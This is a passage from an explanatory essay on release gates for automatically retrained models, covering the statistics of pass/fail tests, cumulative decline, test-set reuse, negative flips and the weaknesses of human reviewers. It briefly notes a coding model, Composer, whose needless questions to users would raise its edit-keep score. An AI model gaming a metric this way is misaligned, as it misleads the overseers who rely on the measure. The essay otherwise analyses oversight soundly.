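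SIFT's rule, which forbids any fall in measured F1, sits between these two. For each critical class, a candidate that is as good as the current model scores lower by chance, and is rejected, about half the time, or slightly less because some scores tie. With three critical classes and independent results, the rule rejects about 88% of such candidates (1 − 0.5³). In the example with 100 cases, the candidate that is two points worse would still pass about 27% of the time.

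*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) measures these mistakes in a simulation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, using test sets of 20 to 200 cases. A simple gate, which accepted a candidate if its pass rate was no more than three points below the incumbent's, released 29% to 42% of the candidates that had become worse. A statistical gate, which estimated the probability of a real loss, released 22% to 35%. The statistical gate treated the two models' results as independent, so a paired comparison might do better, although 20 cases provide little evidence under any method.

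*What Broke & Why* recommends at least 500 test cases and requires the new version to beat the current one by more than a margin that allows for random variation. With 500 cases, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Requiring an improvement suits a team deciding whether a costly new model is worth releasing, but it suits routine retraining less well because a monthly update may only need to maintain performance.

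### Twelve tests a year

A gate that is reliable once can be unreliable over a year. Suppose a bank retrains monthly and each test has a 5% chance of admitting a bad version. If the tests are independent, the chance of admitting at least one during the year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

or 46%. At the pace of Cursor's five-hour cycle, with about 34 versions a week, it would be 83% in a single week. To hold the yearly risk at 5%, each monthly test could have an error rate of only about 0.4%, so the bank would need more labelled cases or would have to reject more good candidates.

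Tests that use the same cases make correlated errors. If the test set contains no court orders, each monthly test will miss a fault in how the model handles them.

Adding checks makes a gate more likely to reject sound candidates. If a gate tests 20 subgroups and each check independently fails 5% of sound candidates, the gate rejects 64% of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that wants to protect many subgroups therefore has to make each check less sensitive or find more test cases, and the smallest subgroups usually have the fewest.

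### Small losses that add up

Even a gate that never makes a statistical mistake can let a model decline. Most gates tolerate a small loss because of random variation, or because a candidate is better in some other way. If each accepted version becomes the standard for the next, these losses can add up, as in the earlier example of Composer's edit rate. *AutoLR* (2026), a system for testing changes to recommender systems, also resets its baseline after every accepted change. Drug researchers call such a cumulative decline "bio-creep", which can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

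Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the approval of updates to medical software. They judged models by sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered neither by more than five percentage points.

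In the first simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the next version reversed the pattern. Every step was acceptable, but after two steps both measures had fallen by 1.25 points. A developer could do this without bad intentions, for example by replacing expensive measurements with cheaper ones. In the second simulation, versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in service at the end, averaged over 50 runs:

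| Policy | What a candidate has to match | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each candidate only with the latest version (Reset) let the model lose seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version (Baseline) prevented this loss but did badly in the second simulation, because the model had by then improved so much that a version much worse than the latest could still beat the first. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations.

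The BAC ("bad approval count") policy compares a candidate with all its predecessors and limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each new test uses up part of an error allowance, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 bad approvals per 15 time steps. A related policy, BABR, also adds to the allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a developer with a record of real improvements gets quicker approvals.

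Both policies also delay good updates. In another simulation, a developer kept retraining on a growing set of patient records, starting with only 20. Over the whole run, the models that BAC approved had an average sensitivity of 0.825, compared with 0.922 for a policy that accepted everything. BAC's average was lower because outdated versions stayed in use while evidence for better ones accumulated. By the end, its model was almost as good as the other policy's (0.952 and 0.958). A hospital with a mature model would lose much less by waiting.

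*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, also found no clear benefit from a gate when the comparison used 2,000 labelled examples per class. A strict gate made results worse in one case. The paper suggests using a gate when a team cannot easily establish that a candidate is comparable to the incumbent, or when rare large losses matter enough to justify the delay. Retraining on pseudo-labels fits this description because nobody has checked most of the training data.

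The guarantees of BAC and BABR also depend on conditions that drift can violate. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which bad versions temporarily looked better than the incumbent. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while never updating would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Operators who retrain because of drift need policies that can cope with shifts, which the paper aims to design.

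Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy cannot both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### How a test set wears out

A fixed test set also becomes less informative each time a team uses it. Developers who learn that a candidate failed will change something and try again, so the test results influence the next candidate even if nobody looks at the test cases. Eventually a version may pass because it suits those particular cases.

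Choosing the best of several candidates can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a team trains ten equally good models, and any two of them differ on 6 of the 100 test cases. The highest scorer will look nearly three points better than the average by luck alone. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on blocking false improvements in model updates, points out that McNemar's test cannot correct for this because it assumes that the team chose the two models before seeing the results. An automatic pipeline can make the same mistake if it retrains with new random settings until a candidate passes. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts are enough to make a bad release more likely than not.

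Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled cases a gate needs to allow for this. Their tool, Ease.ML/CI, tests each new version automatically and tells the developers whether it passed. Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For one test, a standard bound gives

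n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For H tests whose results stay hidden from the developers, it becomes

n = [ln H + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

If the developers learn each result before training the next version, there are 2ᴴ possible sequences of passes and failures, and each could lead to a different model. The bound has to cover all of them:

n = [H · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

With an error of one percentage point and a δ of 0.0001, one test needs about 46,000 labelled cases. Thirty-two tests need about 63,000 if the results stay hidden from developers and 157,000 if developers see them. Allowing an error of five points reduces the last figure to about 6,300. These are worst-case bounds, so a smaller test set may work well in practice, but it would not carry the same guarantee.

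Ease.ML/CI counts how often the team has used a test set and alerts them when they need a new one, for example after 32 tests. The developers can then use the old set for their own experiments. The team can also replace the test set as soon as any candidate passes. Until then, the developers have seen only failures, so only one sequence of results is possible for any given number of tests, and the smaller bound of 63,000 applies.

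The tool can also save labels by first comparing the two models' predictions, which requires no correct answers. If the models disagree on only 10% of cases, people need to label only those. This reduces the work to about 2,200 labels for each new version, still with an error of one point. Renggli and colleagues estimate that this takes three hours at five seconds per label. Judging whether a file is malware or reading a medical scan takes far longer, and the calculation again assumes that the data do not drift.

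The researchers replayed eight versions of a model that classified emotions in short conversations, using 5,509 test items. The simple bound would have required 44,268 labels, but the versions differed so little that the available items were enough for an error of about two points. Under all three sets of rules they tried, the gate kept the seventh version in service rather than replacing it with the eighth, which was consistent with how accuracy on the test items had changed across versions.

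### New errors on familiar cases

A new version can be more accurate overall than the current one and still fail on cases that the current one got right. Researchers call these failures negative flips. Some occur even when nothing important has changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of images and correct the same number.

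More training data can reduce a model's total errors and still introduce new ones. When Yan and colleagues doubled the training data for another classifier, its error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, with negative flips on 4% of images. Out of 10,000 images, the new model corrected about 890 old errors and introduced about 400 new ones. A gate that compared only total errors would show about 490 fewer errors.

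New errors matter especially when people have learned where a model is reliable. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a model's predictions for elderly patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on those patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps following the model's advice.

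They tested the effect with online workers playing a game. In each of 150 rounds, a program called Marvin recommended whether to mark an object as defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned four cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could instead choose a perfect answer that earned nothing. Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to discover which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

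Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better when the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. They did worse than teams with no update when it introduced errors on other objects, because players had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. The players had no expertise in the task and could not judge the objects themselves. A doctor might notice some of an updated model's new mistakes, but probably not all.

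Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

The study trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The new models were better in all six comparisons, but C ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Few operators increase their training data 25-fold at once, so monthly retraining should usually change a model less.

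A gate can reject a candidate that gets too many previously correct cases wrong. One of the most popular rules among Ease.ML/CI's users combines a minimum gain in accuracy with a limit on how many predictions may change. Distinguishing new errors from corrections requires labelled cases. Yan and colleagues found that flipped cases tended to be uncertain ones, but uncertainty did not separate them clearly from the rest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in language models.

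Training can also reduce new errors before a candidate reaches the gate. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for negative flips, which are mistakes on cases that the old model got right. In their experiments, this let them trade accuracy for compatibility. But when Yan and colleagues tried essentially the same penalty on images, it reduced negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7%. Their own method, focal distillation, keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's and gives six times as much weight to cases that the old model got right. It cut negative flips to 2.35%, with almost no change in the error rate.

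The increase in total errors was larger when the new model had twice as much data to learn from. In that case, focal distillation prevented about 113 new errors per 10,000 images but left about 112 more errors in total, because the new model also kept more of the old model's mistakes. This is worthwhile only if a new error harms users more than an old one.

Limits on how many predictions can change are most useful when conditions are stable. After a sudden shift, such as fraudsters moving from large purchases to small ones, a good candidate has to change many predictions. A gate that allows at most 10% of them to change could block the update when the bank most needs it. If the test labels predate the shift, some of the changes will count as new errors even though they are now correct.

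### Old test cases or doubtful new ones

The same problem affects the whole gate. A fixed test set makes versions from different months comparable and can reveal bio-creep, but it gradually stops resembling the cases that the model receives. Suppose 10% of current fraud is of a new type that the test set lacks. A candidate finds 30 percentage points more of the new type than the current version does, and one point less of the older types. In service, it would find 2.1 points more fraud overall (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 1). On the fixed test set it appears one point worse, so a rule like SIFT's would reject it. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge the opposite failure, in which the test cannot reveal that a candidate handles a new kind of document badly because the test set contains none.

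Adding recent cases solves this only if their labels are right. Recorded outcomes arrive late, and they can be misleading when people have acted on the predictions, as in the earlier hospital example. SIFT's language-model judge could label the cases immediately, but the classifier is trained on labels from the same judge. If the judge mislabels a certain kind of contract, the candidate will make the same mistake and the test will count it as correct. Experts who label the pages without seeing either answer could catch such mistakes, but each refresh would take their time, and saving that time was a main reason for automating the labels.

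A team can keep both test sets, one fixed and one recent, and require a candidate to pass on each. This works until a candidate improves on the recent cases and gets worse on the old ones. It may have lost an ability that the bank still needs, or it may have stopped detecting a type of fraud that no longer occurs. The scores are the same in both situations, so someone who knows the business has to decide which old cases still matter.

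## What human review of updates catches and misses

With human approval, a person interprets the test results before every release. Reviewers can draw on knowledge that the tests don't capture, but they tend to defer to the software and often run short of time.

### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer usually works from overall metrics, results for particular groups of cases (slices), examples of errors and notes on what has changed. For a fraud model, these might look as follows:

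| Material | Example | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Candidate finds 66% of recorded fraud, incumbent 57% | Mistakes in the records |
| Slices | Nearly all the gain comes from payments under €20 | Groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Sample errors | Fifty payments that the candidate misjudged | Rare but serious errors |
| Change notes | The training data now include the latest month | Changes in other departments |

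These figures could come from a bank that recently began refunding small disputed payments without investigation, and whose database records every refund as fraud. Suppose the latest 1,000 recorded frauds are really 800 frauds and 200 refunds. The incumbent model flags 70% of the real frauds and 5% of the refunds, or 570 in total. The candidate flags 68% of the real frauds and 60% of the refunds, or 664 in total. The candidate therefore appears nine points better even though it is two points worse at finding real fraud. An automatic test would pass it, because refunds are labelled as fraud in both the training and test data. A reviewer who knew about the refund policy could connect that policy with the odd gain on small payments.

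The way cases are sampled also affects which errors a reviewer finds. Suppose the candidate model gets 1% of all cases wrong that the incumbent gets right. A reviewer who reads 50 random cases has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of these new errors (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But the two models disagree on every new error, so the reviewer can sample from their disagreements instead. If the models disagree on 10% of all cases, one disagreement in ten is a new error, and a reviewer who reads 50 random disagreements has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The reviewer still has to know the right answer to recognise the error.

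Preparing good material for reviewers takes effort, and teams may skip it. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 data scientists, analysts and managers about AutoML, software that automates building machine-learning models. Eight of them actively used it. Participants thought charts could help people check automatically built models, but many made little use of them because good charts took a long time to make and slowed the automation, often with limited benefit.

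A reviewer's confidence is an unreliable measure of a model's quality. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland cite an experiment in which people who interacted with a model became less confident in it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate.

### What only a person is likely to notice

A release gate runs the tests its designers thought of, while a reviewer can question whether those are the right tests. For example, Composer's needless questions would have raised its score on a test of the share of edits that users kept, but someone using the product would soon have found them annoying.

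People can also recognise when the meaning of data has changed. Software can easily detect a switch from euros to cents, but the refunds are harder to detect because they look like any other fraud record. Someone in the disputes department would know about them, but a data scientist might not, so the choice of reviewer matters.

A legal change may not affect the test results. Suppose a new law forbids lenders from using applicants' postcodes, and both the incumbent and the candidate use them. The candidate could still pass every test. A reviewer who has read the law would reject the candidate, but the incumbent would be equally unlawful, so the bank would also have to replace it or switch it off.

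Reviewers may sense a harm before anyone has a way to measure it, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the GPT-4o update. Such impressions are sometimes wrong, but a team can use them to decide what to test next.

Automatic retraining can make some faults harder for people to see. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. The controller compensates for a developing fault, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Similarly, if a sensor slowly loses its calibration, each retrained version of a model adapts to the latest readings, and accuracy stays normal until the sensor fails completely. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. For a retrained model, the team could show reviewers how far the inputs have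 moved over the past year as well as since the last version.

### Evidence from a different task

Nearly all the research on human oversight concerns people who check single outputs, such as one diagnosis or one fraud alert, rather than people who approve new versions of a model. Green (2021) studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and defined oversight as the review of individual predictions. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as audit logs and governance gates, which block a release until it meets set conditions. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

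Checking a model's predictions differs from approving its updates. A doctor might check 50 predictions a day, spend a minute on each and learn within weeks how some of the patients fared. A risk officer might approve twelve versions a year and spend a day on each. The officer has more time to find a problem, but gets far less feedback and never learns how a rejected version would have performed. The officer's mistakes also affect every case until the next release.

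A bank therefore cannot learn much about its own reviewers from error rates in experiments on single outputs. Findings about attention and trust are more likely to apply, because a person who approves a version also receives a verdict from software and usually has other work to do.

### When people improve on the software's verdict

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does under human approval.

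The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A positive value means that the combination did better. Their analysis of 370 such effect sizes gave these averages:

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
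|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

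People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The apparent gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant, although it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks. Results varied widely between experiments.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on every task. People alone correctly identified fake hotel reviews 55% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

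Approving a candidate model means choosing between fixed options, the type of task in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the reviewer or the automatic gate is better depends on what is being judged. A gate that compares two models on 1,000 labelled cases measures accuracy much better than a person who reads 50, so a reviewer who overrules it because the candidate "seems less accurate" will usually make the decision worse. But the reviewer is likely to be the better judge of whether the candidate fits a new law or refund policy.

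This suggests using tests to judge accuracy and people to judge everything else. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend such a division of work, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average g in those three was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps.

A more detailed dashboard may not help either. Across the experiments, showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its output made no significant difference. But the experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality, and an organisation may also want an explanation so that it can answer a customer's complaint.

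### Accepting the verdict on the screen

Automation bias explains some of the loss. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems and decision aids. The bias causes two types of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software gave no warning, as when a reviewer overlooks the unusual gain on small payments. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a candidate marked "pass" when the sample errors clearly show a serious fault.

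Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, so a senior reviewer or a committee may be just as prone to it. They also describe complacency, in which people check automation too little because other tasks compete for their attention. A data scientist who reviews a candidate model between meetings works under these conditions, and having a day for the review would help only if the other tasks were removed.

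Forms are a weak remedy for inattention. According to Bainbridge, managers of automated plants often made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A release form on which the reviewer copies out the candidate model's accuracy has the same weakness. A question such as "Which group of cases improved most, and why?" is harder to answer without thinking.

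People can also trust software too little. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some people ignore good advice from software because they dislike automation. A reviewer with this attitude would reject good updates and leave an outdated model in service.

### Rare faults and fading skills

Most candidate updates in a well-run pipeline are sound, which makes the bad ones harder to catch. If 2% are bad, a person who reviews one update a month will see a bad one about every four years, and may leave the job before seeing any.

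Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. This limit applies to continuous watching, such as an engineer monitoring live charts after a release, and does not mean that someone reading a report will stop noticing errors after 30 minutes. She also observes that operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which applies more directly to reviewers.

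Reviewers' objections are also less convincing when faults are rare. Suppose an organisation reviews 1,000 candidates, of which 20 are bad, and its reviewers object to 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. They raise 16 correct objections and 49 mistaken ones. Because about three in four objections are wrong, managers may start to ignore the objections, even though reviewers catch most of the bad candidates.

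Reviewers can gradually lose the skills that made their judgement useful. Bainbridge explains that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and develop it only by acting and seeing the results. She reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. Similarly, a data scientist who built the first fraud model by hand may remember that one merchant always reports its sales late. A successor who has only approved automatic retrains would not know this.

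Reviewers need current knowledge of the model as well as long experience. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who looks at a model once a month has to rebuild that understanding each time. Reviewers also need more skill to handle an unusual problem than they do on an ordinary day, which is why Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

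If a computer makes decisions faster than people can and uses more factors, an operator cannot verify each step as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task" when the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Similarly, reviewers of a neural network cannot check its parameters one by one and have to judge it by its behaviour.

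### Queues and deadlines

Reviews take time, and the wait grows sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. Suppose a bank has many models, its candidates arrive at random times at an average rate of λ a week, and one reviewer can check an average of μ a week. If the length of a review also varies at random, a standard queueing model gives the average time from a candidate's arrival to a decision, in weeks:

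W = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who can check ten candidates a week takes half a week on average to clear each one when eight arrive a week, one week when nine arrive, and two weeks when 9.5 arrive. A bank could therefore double its delays by adding a few models to the reviewer's list, even though the reviewer still has free time.

Managers can shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers, but asking the existing ones to work faster is cheaper. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a Financial Times article in which Green, a professor at the school, warned that overseers have many cases and "are on a tight schedule". He was discussing decisions about individual Gmail accounts. Reviewers responsible for dozens of models could face the same pressure, especially if managers count completed reviews but not missed faults.

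Bainbridge argues that if a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a pace and by methods that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. At Cursor's pace of about 34 versions a week, reviewing each for an hour would take one person nearly all of a working week. To review versions more thoroughly, a company would have to release fewer of them.

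Developers may also bypass a slow approval process. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a follow-up to Bainbridge's paper, found that cheap cloud computing could make systems less dependable when developers bypassed company procedures. An engineer who can install a new model in minutes is similarly tempted to skip approval if it takes two weeks.

### Reviewers who disagree

Two people applying the same written rules may reach different decisions, whereas an automatic test gives the same answer whenever it runs on the same data with the same settings. For example, two of the researchers on Nirujan and colleagues' review used a list of written criteria to decide which papers to include. Their agreement on titles and abstracts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.43. On the full text of 455 papers, kappa was initially only 0.28, and they resolved the differences through discussion.

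Suppose two model reviewers had the same level of agreement, a kappa of 0.28, and each rejected 10 of the same 100 candidates. They would have only three or four rejections in common. If each candidate went to just one reviewer, many decisions would depend on which reviewer it was.

Nirujan and colleagues applied criteria to a broad topic with many borderline papers, so reviewers of a familiar model might agree more often. A team can check this by having two people review some of the same candidates independently. Discussing the disagreements may also show that a rule is unclear.

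### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people who have formal responsibility for an automated system but little control over it can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

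Early newspaper reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A person who approves a retrained model also relies on measurement tools that others designed. In the refund example, the reviewer would see fraud detection rise from 57% to 66%, but nothing on the screen would show that the labels were wrong. If losses then increased, the reviewer would be on record as having approved the model.

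Elish describes a similar imbalance in a feature that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would choose when to change lanes, but the driver would have to approve each change with the turn signal and would remain responsible for a manoeuvre that the software had planned. A reviewer who has five minutes to approve an update is in much the same position.

The person closest to a failure is not always blamed for it. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s while indicating to the operator that it had not delivered the dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the operators could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. She chose a few well-known accidents and studied how the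 public assigned blame, so her paper does not establish how often reviewers become scapegoats or who would be legally liable.

Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight that government policies expect of them, so requiring it gives a false sense of security and helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Reviewers also have a reason to reject any doubtful update if they get into trouble for approving a bad model but never for delaying a good one. Users then bear the loss from keeping a stale model.

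### Can better review solve these problems?

If an organisation removed the reviewer, nobody would notice the refund policy or the new law. It can try to improve the review instead, although the evidence for the usual remedies is uneven.

**Training** is the most obvious remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that practice alone did not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training and procedures can be ironic in Bainbridge's sense, meaning that they can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For example, a long course on automation bias could convince managers that reviewers no longer need much time.

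Bainbridge nevertheless considers practice essential for keeping skills. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. The two positions are compatible, because training can teach reviewers what a corrupted label looks like without ensuring that they look for one when they are busy. A team could have its reviewers occasionally retrain a model by hand and investigate old releases that went wrong.

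**Seeded faults** are bad candidates that a team deliberately puts into the review queue. They help keep reviewers alert and let the team measure how much the review catches. If reviewers find 12 of 20 seeded faults, their detection rate is about 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Few teams could seed 20 faults among monthly releases, but a team could use a batch of archived candidates instead.

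Bainbridge objects that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. The objection is weaker if reviewers know that faulty candidates are being seeded, are told afterwards which ones they were, and can see that none reach users. Her warning is a judgement about industrial operators, not the result of an experiment, so a team that tries seeding should check whether reviewers start to reject more good candidates.

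Reviewers can assess an update independently before seeing the dashboard, to avoid anchoring on the software's verdict. Green cites research suggesting that making their own decision before seeing an algorithm's advice can help people. This evidence comes from single decisions, but anchoring should work in much the same way when people review a model version. The reviewer could read the change notes, judge a sample of disagreements without knowing which answer came from the candidate, and write down any concerns before opening the test results.

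The independent step adds work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made a system perform worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. A team can avoid some of this extra work by reserving the independent step for questions the tests do not cover.

**Authority to refuse** an update lets reviewers act on their doubts. The testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o lacked it. Green reports that policies often let people override an algorithm, but people frequently use this power badly. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to shut off the pumps, and did so when they should have left them running. Reviewers therefore need good information as well as authority. They also need enough independence from the team that wants to release the model.

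The team can also check whether rejections were justified by keeping each rejected model, running it on later cases without using its predictions, and comparing it with the deployed model when the labels arrive. Reviewers would then get the feedback that Bainbridge considers necessary for skill, and managers would see the improvements lost through mistaken rejections as well as the harm that correct ones prevented.

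Green wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their case for public review and approval. A bank could similarly test its own reviewers before relying on their approval, by giving them archived candidate models, some with known faults. If the reviewers miss most of the faults, requiring their approval will do little to protect customers.

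## Sharing the decision: escalation, staged release and rollback

A team that cannot review every candidate thoroughly can automate routine cycles and involve people at chosen points. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for live models, in fields including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The researchers had expected running a model to need less human supervision than building one, but found the opposite. Engineers preferred to automate routine retraining, but many released changes in stages to a growing share of users, with an engineer reviewing and authorising each stage. Teams also took turns on call to deal with failures.

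The main ways to share the decision differ in when a person acts and what happens if nobody does:

| Arrangement | When a person acts | If nobody responds | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic up to a human approval | Before every release | The incumbent stays | Updates wait, or reviewers hurry |
| Automatic unless a test fails | When the release gate blocks a candidate | The incumbent stays | Blocked candidates pile up |
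| Automatic with a timed veto | Only to object before a deadline | The candidate goes live | The deadline passes before anyone looks |
| Automatic with canary and rollback | When an alert asks for help | Software follows its own rules | Staff ignore alerts or lack the context to act |

### Automatic up to a human approval

In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) propose a retraining process in which no model reaches users without human approval. Their product, Tantular Cyber, checks source code for security flaws. Conventional scanners find the flaws, and a small language model explains them. Software would prepare and test improvements to the language model automatically, then wait for approval from a Model Review Board.

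The proposal divides the work between four roles and uses access permissions to keep them apart. A proposer, which can be a person or a program, suggests changes but never sees the final test cases. An operator runs the jobs, and an independent evaluator controls the tests and sets the pass marks beforehand. The board decides whether to make a candidate the default, offer it as an option or reject it. Nobody on the board may be the only reviewer of their own research.

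Automatic tests can filter out some misleading cases before they reach the board. In an earlier experiment, a shorter prompt raised the share of explanations that cited only real evidence from 56% to 72%, but part of the gain arose because the measure left out explanations that cited nothing. The new prompt also made the advice on fixing flaws worse in 12 paired samples and better in none, so it was rejected under a rule written in advance.

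Ghifiardi and Rachman also found that the model under test can change without anyone noticing. Ollama, the program that ran their models, replaced two model files during a comparison, so some answers came from a different file than the one on record. A board that relied on such a test could approve a version nobody had properly tested. The researchers now plan to record a digital fingerprint of the model with every response.

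*Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a similar rule for a system that forecasts medicine sales. Retraining produces only a candidate model, and each release record includes the approver's name. There is no evidence from real use for either design. Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run their improvement process, and Kazemzadeh and Naderi tested only the forecasting part, on artificial data. Both designs would also have the weaknesses of human review, including automation bias.

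### Automatic unless a test fails

SIFT, the document classifier with a veto, sends people only the candidates that its tests block. This saves less work when the tests block more often. Suppose a company retrains 200 models every week and its tests block 10% of the candidates. If its engineers can investigate only 15 of those 20 a week, the queue grows by five a week and reaches 50 after ten weeks. By then many of the waiting candidates are obsolete, because the company has retrained the same models again.

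Keeping only the newest candidate for each model shortens the queue but can hide a model whose candidates fail every week. The deployed version gets older, while each failure looks new and minor. The company could instead alert engineers when a model has gone too long without a successful update. A sudden shift in the data can also block many sound candidates at once if the test cases are out of date, so the queue may grow fastest when updates are most urgent.

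The engineers never see the candidates that pass, so they cannot notice a fault that no test covers. The company could also send them a random 5% of the passing candidates. In the example, that would add nine candidates a week, more than half of what the engineers can handle.

### Automatic unless someone objects in time

A timed veto releases a candidate model automatically unless somebody objects before a deadline. This prevents a slow reviewer from holding up an update, but it also lets a bad update go live when no reviewer is there to object. Suppose a model retrains every midnight, the veto period lasts 24 hours and reviewers work Monday to Friday. The candidates that are ready at the start of Saturday and Sunday go live before anyone returns to work, so two of the week's seven releases get no human check.

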